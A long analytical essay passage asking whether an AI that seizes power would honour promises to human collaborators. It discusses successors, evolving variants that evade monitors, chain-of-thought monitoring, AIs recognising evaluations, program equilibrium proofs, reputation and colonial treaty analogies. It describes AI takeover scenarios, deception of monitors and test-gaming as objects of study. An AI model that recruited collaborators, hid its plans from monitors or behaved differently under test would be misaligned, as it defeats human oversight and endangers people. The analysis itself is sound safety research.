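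People sometimes honour promises that others made before them. Governments pay debts that earlier governments took on, and companies honour contracts whose signatories have left. Arbel and colleagues note that a corporation can remain the same legal entity even after every part of it has changed. But courts and creditors help hold a corporation to its old obligations. A dominant AI would face neither, so a successor would keep the AI's promises only if it had its own reason to.

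An AI that designs its own successor has good reason to pass on its goals, because a successor with different goals would stop pursuing them. But its promises may be lost even if its goals are passed on perfectly. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might promise its helpers an island because it needs their help, then build a successor that also wants paperclips. If giving them the island no longer serves that goal, neither version has any reason to make the promise part of the successor's design.

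An AI that valued keeping its word for its own sake would have a reason to build a successor that kept its promises. An AI that cared only about paperclips might also have one, if its helpers could inspect the successor's design before they helped and tell from it what the successor would do. Otherwise the AI could get their help by describing a successor that would keep the promises and then building one that wouldn't.

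Frequent changes to the AI make the promise less secure. If each new version had a 90 percent chance of keeping the previous version's commitment to its helpers, the commitment would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten versions and about a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty. These figures are invented, and they may be too pessimistic about later versions, since an AI might get better at preserving its values as it becomes more capable. In that case, the changes most likely to break the promise would come early, while the AI still understood itself poorly and its developers could still retrain it.

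Gradual change also makes it hard to say when a successor has replaced the original. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one until none of the originals remain. An AI might receive new weights one month and new instructions the next while keeping its name and records. For a collaborator, the dangerous change would be the one that removed the AI's reason to keep its promise, even if everything else stayed the same.

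### When the less generous versions spread

An AI population can lose its commitment to helpers even if no individual AI ever changes its mind. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Some variants give humans a share, while others keep everything. Monitors catch some of the ones that keep everything and take away part of what they have. Those variants still spread if

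detection × penalty < gift

where "detection" is the chance that monitors catch a variant that keeps everything, "penalty" is the fraction of its resources that it then loses, and "gift" is the fraction that a generous variant gives away.

Suppose monitors have a 10 percent chance of catching such a variant and take 40 percent of its resources when they do. Its expected loss is 4 percent. If generous variants give away 5 percent, then for every 100 units, a generous variant keeps 95 and one that gives nothing keeps 96 on average. This small difference compounds. If variants that give nothing start with 1 percent of the resources, they will hold half after about 440 rounds of growth, which is more than four centuries if each round lasts a year, or a little over fourteen months if each lasts a day.

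Monitoring becomes less reliable if the monitors come from the same population. In Mohseni's version of this case, detection falls in proportion to the share of variants that keep everything. If detection starts at 25 percent and the penalty is again 40 percent, the expected loss is 10 percent at first, so variants that keep everything die out while they are rare. But if they reach half the population, detection falls to 12.5 percent and the expected loss to 5 percent, which equals the gift, and above that share they take over.

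Selection for variants that refuse to pay is a greater danger to a settlement with all of humanity than to a bargain with a few people. Under the earlier assumptions, 800 richly rewarded helpers would receive one hundred-thousandth of all resources. With the same detection and penalty as in the first example, a variant would lose far more by refusing to pay its share than it would save. Even with no monitoring, variants that refused would need about 460,000 rounds to grow from 1 percent to half of the population. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to deprive the helpers of their reward very soon, though a deliberate decision to stop paying could do so at once.

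Mohseni's result also depends on each variant keeping its own resources and using them to grow. That might describe a group of AIs that shared power, but a dominant AI could set every copy's budget centrally. Paying the helpers would then not reduce what a copy had for its own growth, because the payment would come from common funds.

If power is shared, the AIs may leave the payment to one another. Mohseni finds that when several AIs all care somewhat about humans, each benefits from what the others give and so has less reason to give. A promise could fail in the same way if every AI wanted the helpers to be rewarded but did not mind which AI did it. An AI that insisted on keeping its own word could not leave the payment to others. An indexical goal of this kind lets one copy disregard another's promise, but it could also make an AI more likely to keep its own.

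### Work handed to subordinate AIs

A large AI system may use one subordinate AI to recruit human collaborators and another to reward them. The recruiter could promise a collaborator a country to govern that it has no power to grant. In that case, the promise would bind the system only if the AI in control had authorised it or accepted it afterward.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, a company owned by humans and run by AIs. Its owner would give a managing AI a secure digital certificate, and the manager could grant its subordinates narrower permissions. A contract made without the certificate would not count as the company's. Collaborators of a would-be dominant AI could ask its recruiter for similar proof of authority. Quisling had no such proof of how far Rosenberg's support committed Germany. But a certificate would only show who had made the promise.

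The AI in control might prefer to leave the recruiter's authority unclear. An AI that cared about its word but interpreted it narrowly could let recruiters promise whatever attracted helpers, then later say it had promised nothing itself. It might see no conflict with its values, even though the helpers would have good reason to consider this a breach.

Even when the AI in control has made the promise itself, it may leave the work to a subordinate with other priorities. Suppose it orders a subordinate to keep 800 people in comfort but also rewards it for reducing costs. The subordinate might gradually cut back their medicine and living space while still reporting that all 800 were alive. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers of algorithmic corporations to guard against such failures by choosing subordinates that share their goals and auditing them, because careless managers would lose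 resources and eventually run out of computing power. A dominant AI would not be under the same competitive pressure. It would still want to protect resources that mattered to it, but it might spend very little effort checking how the 800 people were treated.

Terboven's superiors had more at stake than that and still did little to restrain him. Goebbels, the propaganda minister, complained in his diary that Terboven's bullying was turning Norwegians against Germany. Terboven kept his post until 7 May 1945, the day before Germany's surrender. A dominant AI could probably replace a bad subordinate much more easily, but it would notice the problem only if the people under that subordinate mattered enough to it.

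## Whether an AI's promise can be verified

An AI's human collaborators would want to know, before helping it, how it would treat them and whether later versions would treat them the same way. A verifiable commitment is a promise whose recipient can check, before acting on it, that the other side will keep it. If people could check an AI's promise this way, they could refuse to help any AI that was going to break its word. An AI that needed their help would then have a selfish reason to be one that keeps its promises.

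### The driver in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers her a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay her until they get there. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. A blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there. He would have done better as someone who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

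He can't escape by simply deciding to pay. He knows he will have no reason to pay once he is home, and Parfit argues that people can't decide to do something they know they won't do. He would first have to become a different sort of person.

The driver does not need to be very good at reading faces. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) values the rescue at $1,000,000 and the payment at $1,000. Let *q* be the probability that the driver judges a traveller correctly, and assume that she takes only those she expects to pay. A traveller who will pay then gets home with probability *q*, and one who won't gets home with probability 1 − *q*. Being a payer is better on average if

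q × 999,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000

which is true when *q* is only slightly above one half.

The required accuracy rises with the size of the promise. If an AI promised its helpers half of what it hoped to win, it would do better by being the kind of AI that keeps its promises only if they could correctly judge whether it was that kind at least two-thirds of the time. If it promised nine-tenths, they would have to be right about 91 percent of the time. A promise of pensions for a few hundred people therefore needs much less accurate verification than a treaty with humanity. This assumes that the AI cannot easily fake being a promise-keeper, just as the man in the desert could not.

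Once the AI has won, verification adds nothing to the right-hand side of the inequality C ≤ S + P + T + V. Similarly, the driver can't take the man back to the desert if he refuses to pay after he gets home. Her judgement affects only which travellers get home, so a traveller who pays must still have his own reason to do so when he arrives.

Philosophers disagree about whether paying is rational at that point. On the self-interest theory that Parfit examines, paying is irrational, but it is rational to make oneself beforehand into someone who will pay. *Functional Decision Theory* defends acting as one would have committed oneself to act, so on that view the traveller should pay. An AI that followed the self-interest theory would have to change itself before the bargain, and the change would have to last after its victory. An AI that followed functional decision theory would not need to change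 itself, but it would have a reason to keep its promise only if its helpers had been able to predict what it would do. If they had merely hoped it would keep its promise, their help did not depend on whether it would, so it could break the promise.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when each side can read the other perfectly. They usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each get 1.

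In another version of the game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 3. This arrangement is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

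*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no program can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

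Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This is not obvious, since both defecting also seems consistent. And if each tried to run the other to see what it did, each would have to run the other running itself, and so on without end. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

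1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A has a proof, B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, both statements are true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the formal system in which they search can prove it.
4. Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Here X is "A and B", so there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
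5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system that covers ordinary arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only when it can also prove X. Step 4 looks like a trick because it seems that any sensible system should be able to prove this for every X. The statement is provable for the FairBots' cooperation because their code makes them cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate. The same doesn't hold for defection, because neither program acts on a proof that the other will defect.

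Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. A practical version has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates this result from the other half of the argument, that neither player would gain by switching programs. FairBot can't find a proof that a defecting program will cooperate, so the defecting program gets a payoff of 1.

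### Helping whoever asks

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot.

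They defend this with the example of a cold virus. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital, but it didn't, and in that sense it cooperated. Nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends, because the virus would have behaved the same way whatever its host did.

Collaborators who help an AI because of an attractive offer, without being able to tell whether it will keep its promise, are in CooperateBot's position, since they would help just as readily if the AI were going to cheat them. An AI that worked like PrudentBot could keep its bargains with others who could read it and still give these collaborators nothing.

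These results are far from applying to real bargains. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their work means that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet". The players must exchange their source code with perfect reliability, and the proof searches could take impossibly long. The program a player reads must also be the one that later runs, and it won't be if the AI has since replaced itself with a successor.

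Even very short programs can be hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that some programs one would expect to defect against each other cooperate instead. One of its programs, DupocBot, takes only a few lines to write down and defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. The outcome between DupocBot and another of the paper's programs, CupodBot, remained open until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it.

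Perfect reading may not be necessary, though. Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that get only partial information about each other, for example that they belong to the same family of models. If a program learns nothing about its opponent, the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and defect. In their experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. The driver in the desert likewise needed only to guess a little better than chance. But the partial information in these experiments is correct, while a real AI could try to plant misleading signs.

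### The used-car buyer

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the human side of the problem with the example of buying a used car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The seller knows whether it works, insists that it does, and wants $8,000. At that price, the buyer breaks even on average if the car has an 80 percent chance of working (0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000).

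A buyer who can't tell which cars work loses money on average even when many sellers are honest. If 60 percent of the cars work, buying one at random loses $2,000 on average, so the buyer doesn't buy and the honest sellers lose a sale. A mechanic who was never wrong would let the buyer buy only working cars, for an average gain of $1,200 per car inspected.

But the share of working cars may not stay at 60 percent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, most sellers are cleverer than the buyer and can tell whether he knows anything about cars. If he doesn't, they offer him the broken ones, though the same sellers might be honest with a mechanic. On this view, an AI might keep its promises to parties that can tell whether it will keep them, but break its promises to humans because they can't tell.

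The 80 percent figure applies only to these stakes. Collaborators who would give up something worth 8 for a reward worth 100 need only 8 percent confidence that the AI will deliver. An AI can therefore make up for a doubtful promise by promising more, and it loses nothing by doing so if it doesn't intend to deliver. This works only up to a point, because an absurdly generous offer is itself a reason for suspicion.

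Humans might also find it difficult to insist on proof that the AI will keep its promises. If ten people could each give the AI the access it needs and nine of them demanded verification, the AI would go to the tenth. Their demand would give the AI no incentive to be honest unless they could stop the tenth from helping. A deal that required the consent of a whole government or company would be less vulnerable to this problem.

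### Reading a model's internals

The most direct check would be to look inside the AI for its plans. Anyone with a copy can inspect its weights, but nobody knows how to read a plan from them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers could identify some patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, and could train probes, simple detectors that use this activity to flag some kinds of false statement. Neither method came close to showing whether a model would keep its promises to collaborators after taking over the world.

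Even a perfect lie detector could not verify an AI's promise, because an AI can be sincere and still wrong about what it will want later. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would have to predict from the present AI what superintelligence it would become and how that superintelligence would decide, which they consider far harder than detecting a lie.

An AI could try to make its promise verifiable by writing it as a short program that people could read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random strings. Models made more mistakes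 with strategies that involved chance.

In a second experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other and could inspect each other's earlier code. The programs by models instructed to deceive attempted more exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

How confident a collaborator can be in an AI that passes a check on its promise depends on how many AIs are honest to begin with. Suppose the check were right 88 percent of the time about both honest and dishonest AIs, and the collaborator needed 80 percent confidence. If only one AI in ten was honest, an AI that passed would have a 45 percent chance of being honest. More than a third of AIs would have to be honest for a pass to give the collaborator enough confidence.

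A readable program would also have to stay in control of the reward. A collaborator might correctly conclude that the program would send the pension every month, but a dominant AI would own the computer running the program and could switch it off.

### Reading its written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is much easier to understand than the model's weights, and it sometimes contains a plan that the model does not mention in its answer. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a good deal from these records.

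A model's written reasoning is less useful for predicting whether it will break a promise than for detecting a hacking attempt. A model planning an attack may need to work through the steps, and some of them will appear in the text. A model planning to break a promise in ten years has nothing to work through yet. Another model may not have considered whether to keep its promise, so its reasoning would contain no sign of a breach even if it later commits one.

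Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that monitoring of behaviour and chains of thought is often inadequate. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Later models might not reason in words at all. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary 2028 model that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read as text. Such a successor would leave no comparable record, even if today's model wrote down every thought.

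### Tests of past conduct

An AI's record of keeping promises before it takes power doesn't show whether it will keep them afterward, because even an AI that will later break its promises has practical reasons to keep them until then. Redwood Research gives the example of a misaligned AI that never attempts to take over and does what people ask most of the time because it expects them to be watching, so its record would look good.

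A better test would make the AI believe it had already won. Developers put models into invented situations to see how they behave, and this was a regular part of evaluating new models in 2025 and 2026. They could convince a model that it controlled the world's power supply, then have a former helper ask for the money it had promised. But an AI may recognise the test. Suppose that half of all AIs would really pay, and that the other half pay only when they suspect a test. A payment would then give at least 80 percent confidence that the AI would really pay only if the dishonest AIs suspected a test no more than a quarter of the time. Repeating the test would help only if an AI that recognised the first one might miss the next.

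A more capable AI is more likely to notice that it is being tested, and a successor would probably be better at this than the version people had tested. A successor with different goals would inherit its predecessor's reputation without having earned it.

### Tools that the AI supplies

If people can't build a reliable check, the AI might offer to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people could not tell whether its tools and theories were real, just as they could not trust a safeguard it had designed.

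That objection doesn't fully apply to proof checkers. A person doesn't have to trust the author of a mathematical proof if a small, well-tested program can check each step. Duclaux and colleagues used one such program, Lean, to check their results about programs that read each other, so readers don't have to take even their longest argument on trust. An AI could likewise write a proof too long for any human to follow, and humans could check it with such a program.

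The collaborators would then need to know that the proof was about the right thing. A proof might show that a payment program contains no errors without showing that the program will keep running. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no known theorem that one could prove about an AI in an unknown environment and that would also mean, in ordinary terms, that the AI would be good for everyone. A theorem about one pension would be more modest, but it would still have to cover everything the AI might do to the pensioner, the money and itself. Nobody in 2026 could state such a theorem, let alone prove it.

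### An enforcer that both sides build

If two superintelligences jointly built an enforcer, neither would have to trust the other to behave well later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, though they consider such marriages a slow and unreliable way to make peace. The rulers also can't design their child, as the superintelligences could design the enforcer.

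Humans and an AI might try to build such an enforcer together. It could be simpler than the AI, since it would need to understand only the bargain and how to enforce it. But an enforcer clever enough to restrain a would-be dominant AI would be as hard for humans to understand as the AI itself. No one had built one by 2026.

An enforcer would handle successors better than the other checks, because it could hold a later version of the AI to the bargain without anyone having to predict that version's goals. But it would have to grow more powerful as the AI did. Eventually the enforcer would itself be the dominant AI, and the collaborators would depend on it having kept the purpose they gave it.

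### When humans make the promise

Some AI safety researchers have considered the opposite bargain, in which humans who are still in control promise to reward an AI later for its help. The AI might reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research or point out security flaws. Like a human collaborator dealing with a dominant AI, it would have trouble verifying the promise. Its developers can edit its memory and control what it sees, and they routinely test it on invented situations, so it has good reason to doubt that an offer is real.

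Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would donate money to it for a particular AI, and the foundation would invest most of it until society was stable and people could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. By then, they might have much better tools for reading its motives from stored records. Postponing the check solves part of the verification problem for the developer, but an AI's human collaborators can't do the same, because their help is what puts the AI beyond their control.

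The trustees are included because an AI is not a legal person and can't sue. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests instead using several people whom the AI trusts. The developer would sign a contract with each person, agreeing to pay them if the AI behaves as required, and each person would promise the AI to spend the money as the AI wishes. A court could make the developer pay, but nobody could make these people keep their promises to the AI, so the scheme depends on their character. In the discussion below the proposal, Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises and rather little from the law.

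These arrangements are useless if the AI believes the contract is fake. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* therefore proposes that developers never deceive AIs about deals, even in experiments. Developers could also choose a piece of text, an "honesty string", and always tell the truth when it appears. They would filter the string out of ordinary users' messages to prevent misuse. A third proposal is to compensate an AI that has harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if they had misled it.

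People have a little experience with such deals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving its developers, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no effect beyond that of letting the model take its objection to Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. The experiment shows that people can keep a promise to an AI when doing so costs little, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI would keep its own promises.

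In the same discussion of Nardo's proposal, Stephen Fowler worried that if bargaining with misaligned AIs became acceptable, individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. An AI seeking dominance might find its collaborators among them.

An AI could also collaborate with another AI. Redwood Research considers an early misaligned AI that could help a more powerful successor take over in the hope of a reward. It compares this AI to someone in a besieged city who is thinking of betraying it to the attackers, and notes that the historical record for such traitors is mixed. The early AI also can't negotiate terms, because the successor doesn't exist yet. Redwood concludes that the early AI would usually do better to make a deal with humans.

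### What would still work after the victory

Most ways of securing human promises to AIs depend on a third party. A foundation's trustees need courts to enforce its charter, and trusted friends need a legal system that will make a large company pay them. Both proposals are meant for AIs that cannot yet take over, and Redwood Research expects a powerful AI that always wants more to ignore the offer and try to take over. If such an AI set up a foundation for its human helpers, it could close the foundation soon after taking over.

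An AI could adopt an honesty string of its own, a phrase meant to accompany only true statements. It could build up an impressive record by using the phrase truthfully a thousand times before its victory. But the AI would gain most from using the phrase falsely on the promise that mattered most, and its collaborators would have no way to tell that use from the earlier truthful ones.

The idea of settling accounts later partly applies here, because a dominant AI might be extremely good at investigating the past. It could establish exactly who had helped it and reject false claims. An honest AI would then have no excuse for withholding the promised rewards, but this ability would not make a dishonest AI keep its promises.

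The remaining possibility is that the AI itself has a reason to pay, one that lasts through every later version and that people can detect before they help. Detecting it could be somewhat easier than verifying that an AI was safe for everyone, since the promise might concern only a few people and a modest sum. But both tasks require people to predict what a far more capable AI will do when nobody can stop it. If collaborators could make that prediction for their own reward, both they and the people they were about to betray would be well on the way to being able to choose an AI that didn't need to be bribed.

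## Reputation and competition among AIs

A dominant AI no longer needs its collaborators to trust it, but it may still want other parties to. If those parties would stop dealing with it after seeing it break a promise, it has a selfish reason to keep its promises to collaborators who can no longer help it.

The usual explanation for why self-interested parties keep their word is that they expect to deal with each other again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 instead of 3. If the partner never cooperates again, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so cheating loses overall when the discount factor is above 0.5. A more forgiving strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Yudkowsky and Soares note on the If Anyone Builds It website that something like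 tit for tat usually wins tournaments in which successful strategies multiply.

If both players know which round is the last, they will cheat in every round. They will cheat in the last one whatever happened before it, so good behaviour in the second-to-last round earns nothing and they cheat there too, and so on back to the first. If each round instead has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, the players can always expect nine more on average.

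For the AI and its collaborators, its victory is the last round. Its dealings with others may continue, however. Let *v* be what the AI gains in each later period because some audience trusts it, *r* the chance that breaking the promise destroys that trust for good, and *d* the discount factor. Reputation alone is then a good enough reason to keep a promise of cost C if

r × v × d/(1 − d) ≥ C

The left-hand side is the lost-trust term, T, in the inequality C ≤ S + P + T + V. If C is 5, *v* is 1 and the discount factor *d* is 0.9, T is 9*r*, so the AI keeps its promise only if *r*, the chance that breaking it would lose trust, is at least 0.56. If *d* is 0.8, T is at most 4, and the AI breaks its promise even if it is certain to lose trust. If *d* is 0.99, a chance of just over 5 percent is enough for the AI to keep its promise.

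### People and subordinates

An AI that took over one country at a time would need new collaborators in each. They would look at how it had treated the previous ones, so it would have good reason to keep its promises as long as several countries remained. After the last country fell, it could break its promises to all its collaborators at once. Recruits in that country should foresee this, since no later recruits would be watching how the AI treated them. If the AI also controlled the news, it could cheat most of its collaborators and show only a few contented ones on television.

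Subordinate AIs could give a dominant AI a more lasting reason to keep its promises to humans. If they had goals of their own and saw it discard its human helpers, they might expect the same treatment once they became obsolete. But the dominant AI would not need their trust if it could retrain them or if they were copies that shared its goals.

Independent rivals matter more, because they could have a lot to offer the AI and might be able to hurt it. But punishing the AI would usually hurt them too. A rival that gains 2 units a year from trading with the AI would lose that gain if it stopped, and it has little reason to stop unless the AI's broken promise to humans suggests that the AI might cheat it next.

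### Whether other AIs would fear being next

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that law could protect humans from much more capable machines. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares the situation to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he adds that some people are already many times more powerful than others but still obey the law because they fear what would follow if they broke the peace.

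Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on repeated trade, which ends if humans have nothing left to sell. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* tries to avoid assuming that humans will always have something to sell. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and take Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. He argues that AIs that robbed humans would have the same fear of one another, even if humans produced nothing.

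In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi supports this with the example of the Bolshevik confiscations after 1917, when Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't. An AI with a job would have no reason to worry when others robbed people without one. Assadi replied that the weakest working AIs would eventually become obsolete too, while still owning what they had earned. They would then be in the same position as the humans, so they should oppose any rule that allowed others to rob those who produce nothing. This argument requires that AI progress continues and that nobody can keep upgrading old AIs so that they stay useful. Assadi said that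 if AIs can be upgraded forever, perhaps humans can be too, but Filan expected AIs to be much easier to upgrade.

The fear of being next also has a last-round problem. The last and most capable generation of AIs has no successors to fear, so it can rob the generation before it. If that generation expects to be robbed whatever it does, it gains nothing by sparing its own predecessors. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the AIs deciding whether to rob humans. Uncertainty about which generation is the last would help, as it does in other repeated games. AXRP's guest and host discussed a related case, in which AIs eventually run out of major advances in their ability to coordinate, and agreed that the argument would then have to rest on the strongest AIs' fear of a general strike by the weaker ones.

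Filan also pointed out that people who eat pigs don't stop for fear that AIs will one day treat them the same way. Assadi answered that pigs observe no rule against killing. He added that most people have never thought about what AIs might do to them, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and his impression was that most of them still eat meat. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that fear of a stronger party does not reliably make anyone kinder to a weaker one.

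If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* rejects Assadi's main step. It argues that people who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief, and that AIs could likewise respect one another's property without respecting that of humans. The AIs would all much prefer this to pretending that humans own most of the Earth. The article compares such ownership to mice legally owning most of the property in a city, and predicts that the humans living there would soon hold almost all the power.

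Both comparisons fit humanity as a whole better than they fit a few collaborators. The man made no promise to the hen, but the AI would have made promises to its collaborators, and a rival AI considering an alliance would want to know how it had treated its previous allies, including the human ones. The mice's position is unstable partly because they own so much, whereas a few hundred collaborators' pensions would hardly be worth taking.

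A rival AI could still conclude that an AI that betrayed its human collaborators wouldn't necessarily betray the rival too. The humans could neither check the AI's promise nor punish it for cheating, but the rival may be able to do both. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cheats once, early on, to see whether the other player retaliates. It then exploits players who never do and tries to restore cooperation with those who do. A player who retaliates would not have reason to expect exploitation just because it saw this strategy exploit someone helpless.

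How much a rival learns from the betrayal depends on what it believed before. Suppose the rival was 80 percent confident that the AI would keep its promises to it, with a 20 percent chance that the AI kept all its promises and a 60 percent chance that it kept only those the other side could check. The betrayal rules out the first possibility, so the rival's confidence falls to 60/80, or 75 percent. If the two chances were reversed, its confidence would fall from 80 to 50 percent. Betraying humans therefore damages an AI's reputation most if others had expected it to be honest with everyone, and very little if they already assumed that AIs are honest only with their equals.

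Other AIs might learn nothing from how the AI treats its human collaborators if they could inspect its mind and check directly whether it would cheat them. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AIs will have ways to do this, or will redesign themselves so that other AIs can check them easily. Assadi is more doubtful, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one side could hide a back door in an enforcer that both had built. A less capable AI might also lack the skill to inspect a more capable one.

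A rival AI that could not check whether the dominant AI was being honest would be in much the same position as the human collaborators. If the dominant AI were honest only with those who could check, it would be free to cheat this rival too, so the rival should be alarmed if the humans were cheated. But the dominant AI would probably value this rival's trust less than that of any other.

### Treaties with weaker peoples

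European colonial powers broke treaties and drove Native American tribes from treaty land while other governments were watching, so their record is a rough test of the reputation argument. Any damage they expected to their reputation did not stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that other governments already did not fully trust these powers, so they had no spotless reputation to lose. The people who made the decisions may also have felt nothing about betraying strangers who could no longer threaten them.

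Assadi thinks the United States suffered for betraying Native American tribes it had treaties with. Under Andrew Jackson, the federal government took land from the Cherokees and other tribes and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He claims that other tribes then found it much harder to take American offers seriously, and that this made the Indian Wars worse. He doesn't estimate how much worse, and the loss of trust did not save the Cherokees' land.

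Both accounts could be right, because the other tribes learned the most from the betrayal but had the least to offer the government. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the discount factor is again 0.9 and keeping the treaty means giving up 5. If the government has a 90 percent chance of losing the other tribes' trust, worth 0.3 a year, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 9, or about 2.4. A 5 percent chance of losing foreign governments' trust, worth 3 a year, adds about 1.4. The total is less than 5, so the government breaks the treaty. A dominant AI might make a similar calculation, with weak AIs and the remaining free humans in place of the tribes and its strongest rivals in place of the foreign governments.

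The British record in India was mixed. Mir Jafar soon lost the real power in Bengal to the East India Company, but Assadi points out that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. A prince who saw others keep their estates had a reason to cooperate, so the British may have been protecting a useful reputation. Or they may have needed the princes' help to govern.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't name any of the treaties that European powers mostly kept with Native Americans, so it is hard to tell whether these powers had more to lose by breaking them or were just more honourable.

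Assadi considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that served the expropriators' interests. Europeans there met a people who had been isolated for thousands of years and who, by his account, had no authorities to negotiate with, so the expropriation did not break a bargain. He concludes that AIs are more likely to expropriate humans if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encounters human society than if many kinds of AI gradually join human organisations. The collaborators would be relying on the promises of an AI that seized power through a conspiracy, which is closer to the sudden case.

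### Rulers who compete for people

Rival AIs could also protect people even if they draw no conclusions from a broken promise. Thompson models several equally strong AIs, each of which can take what it likes from the people in its own area but nothing from the other AIs. The local AI again wants zinc. If it steals everything, some of the miners move to a rival's area for good, and the AI loses their future production. It can instead "skim", taking little enough that they stay. The patience condition is the same as for taxing under a single ruler, although in that case the AI loses production because people work less, not because they leave.

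How much the AI leaves people depends on how much the next-best ruler would take. If miners would lose 6 each period under a rival, the local AI can take 5 and keep them. If they would lose 9, it can take 8. Thompson assumes the rival would take less than everything, for example because it has little use for zinc or is more benevolent.

Like Thompson's single ruler, the local AI never pays for zinc, and it has no particular reason to reward past help. A retired collaborator has no future production, so they can't threaten to take it elsewhere as a miner can.

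The collaborator might know something a rival would want, such as how the AI took power or where its defences are weak. That would give the AI a reason to keep the collaborator content. But the AI could also stop them from leaving, or kill them before they told anyone.

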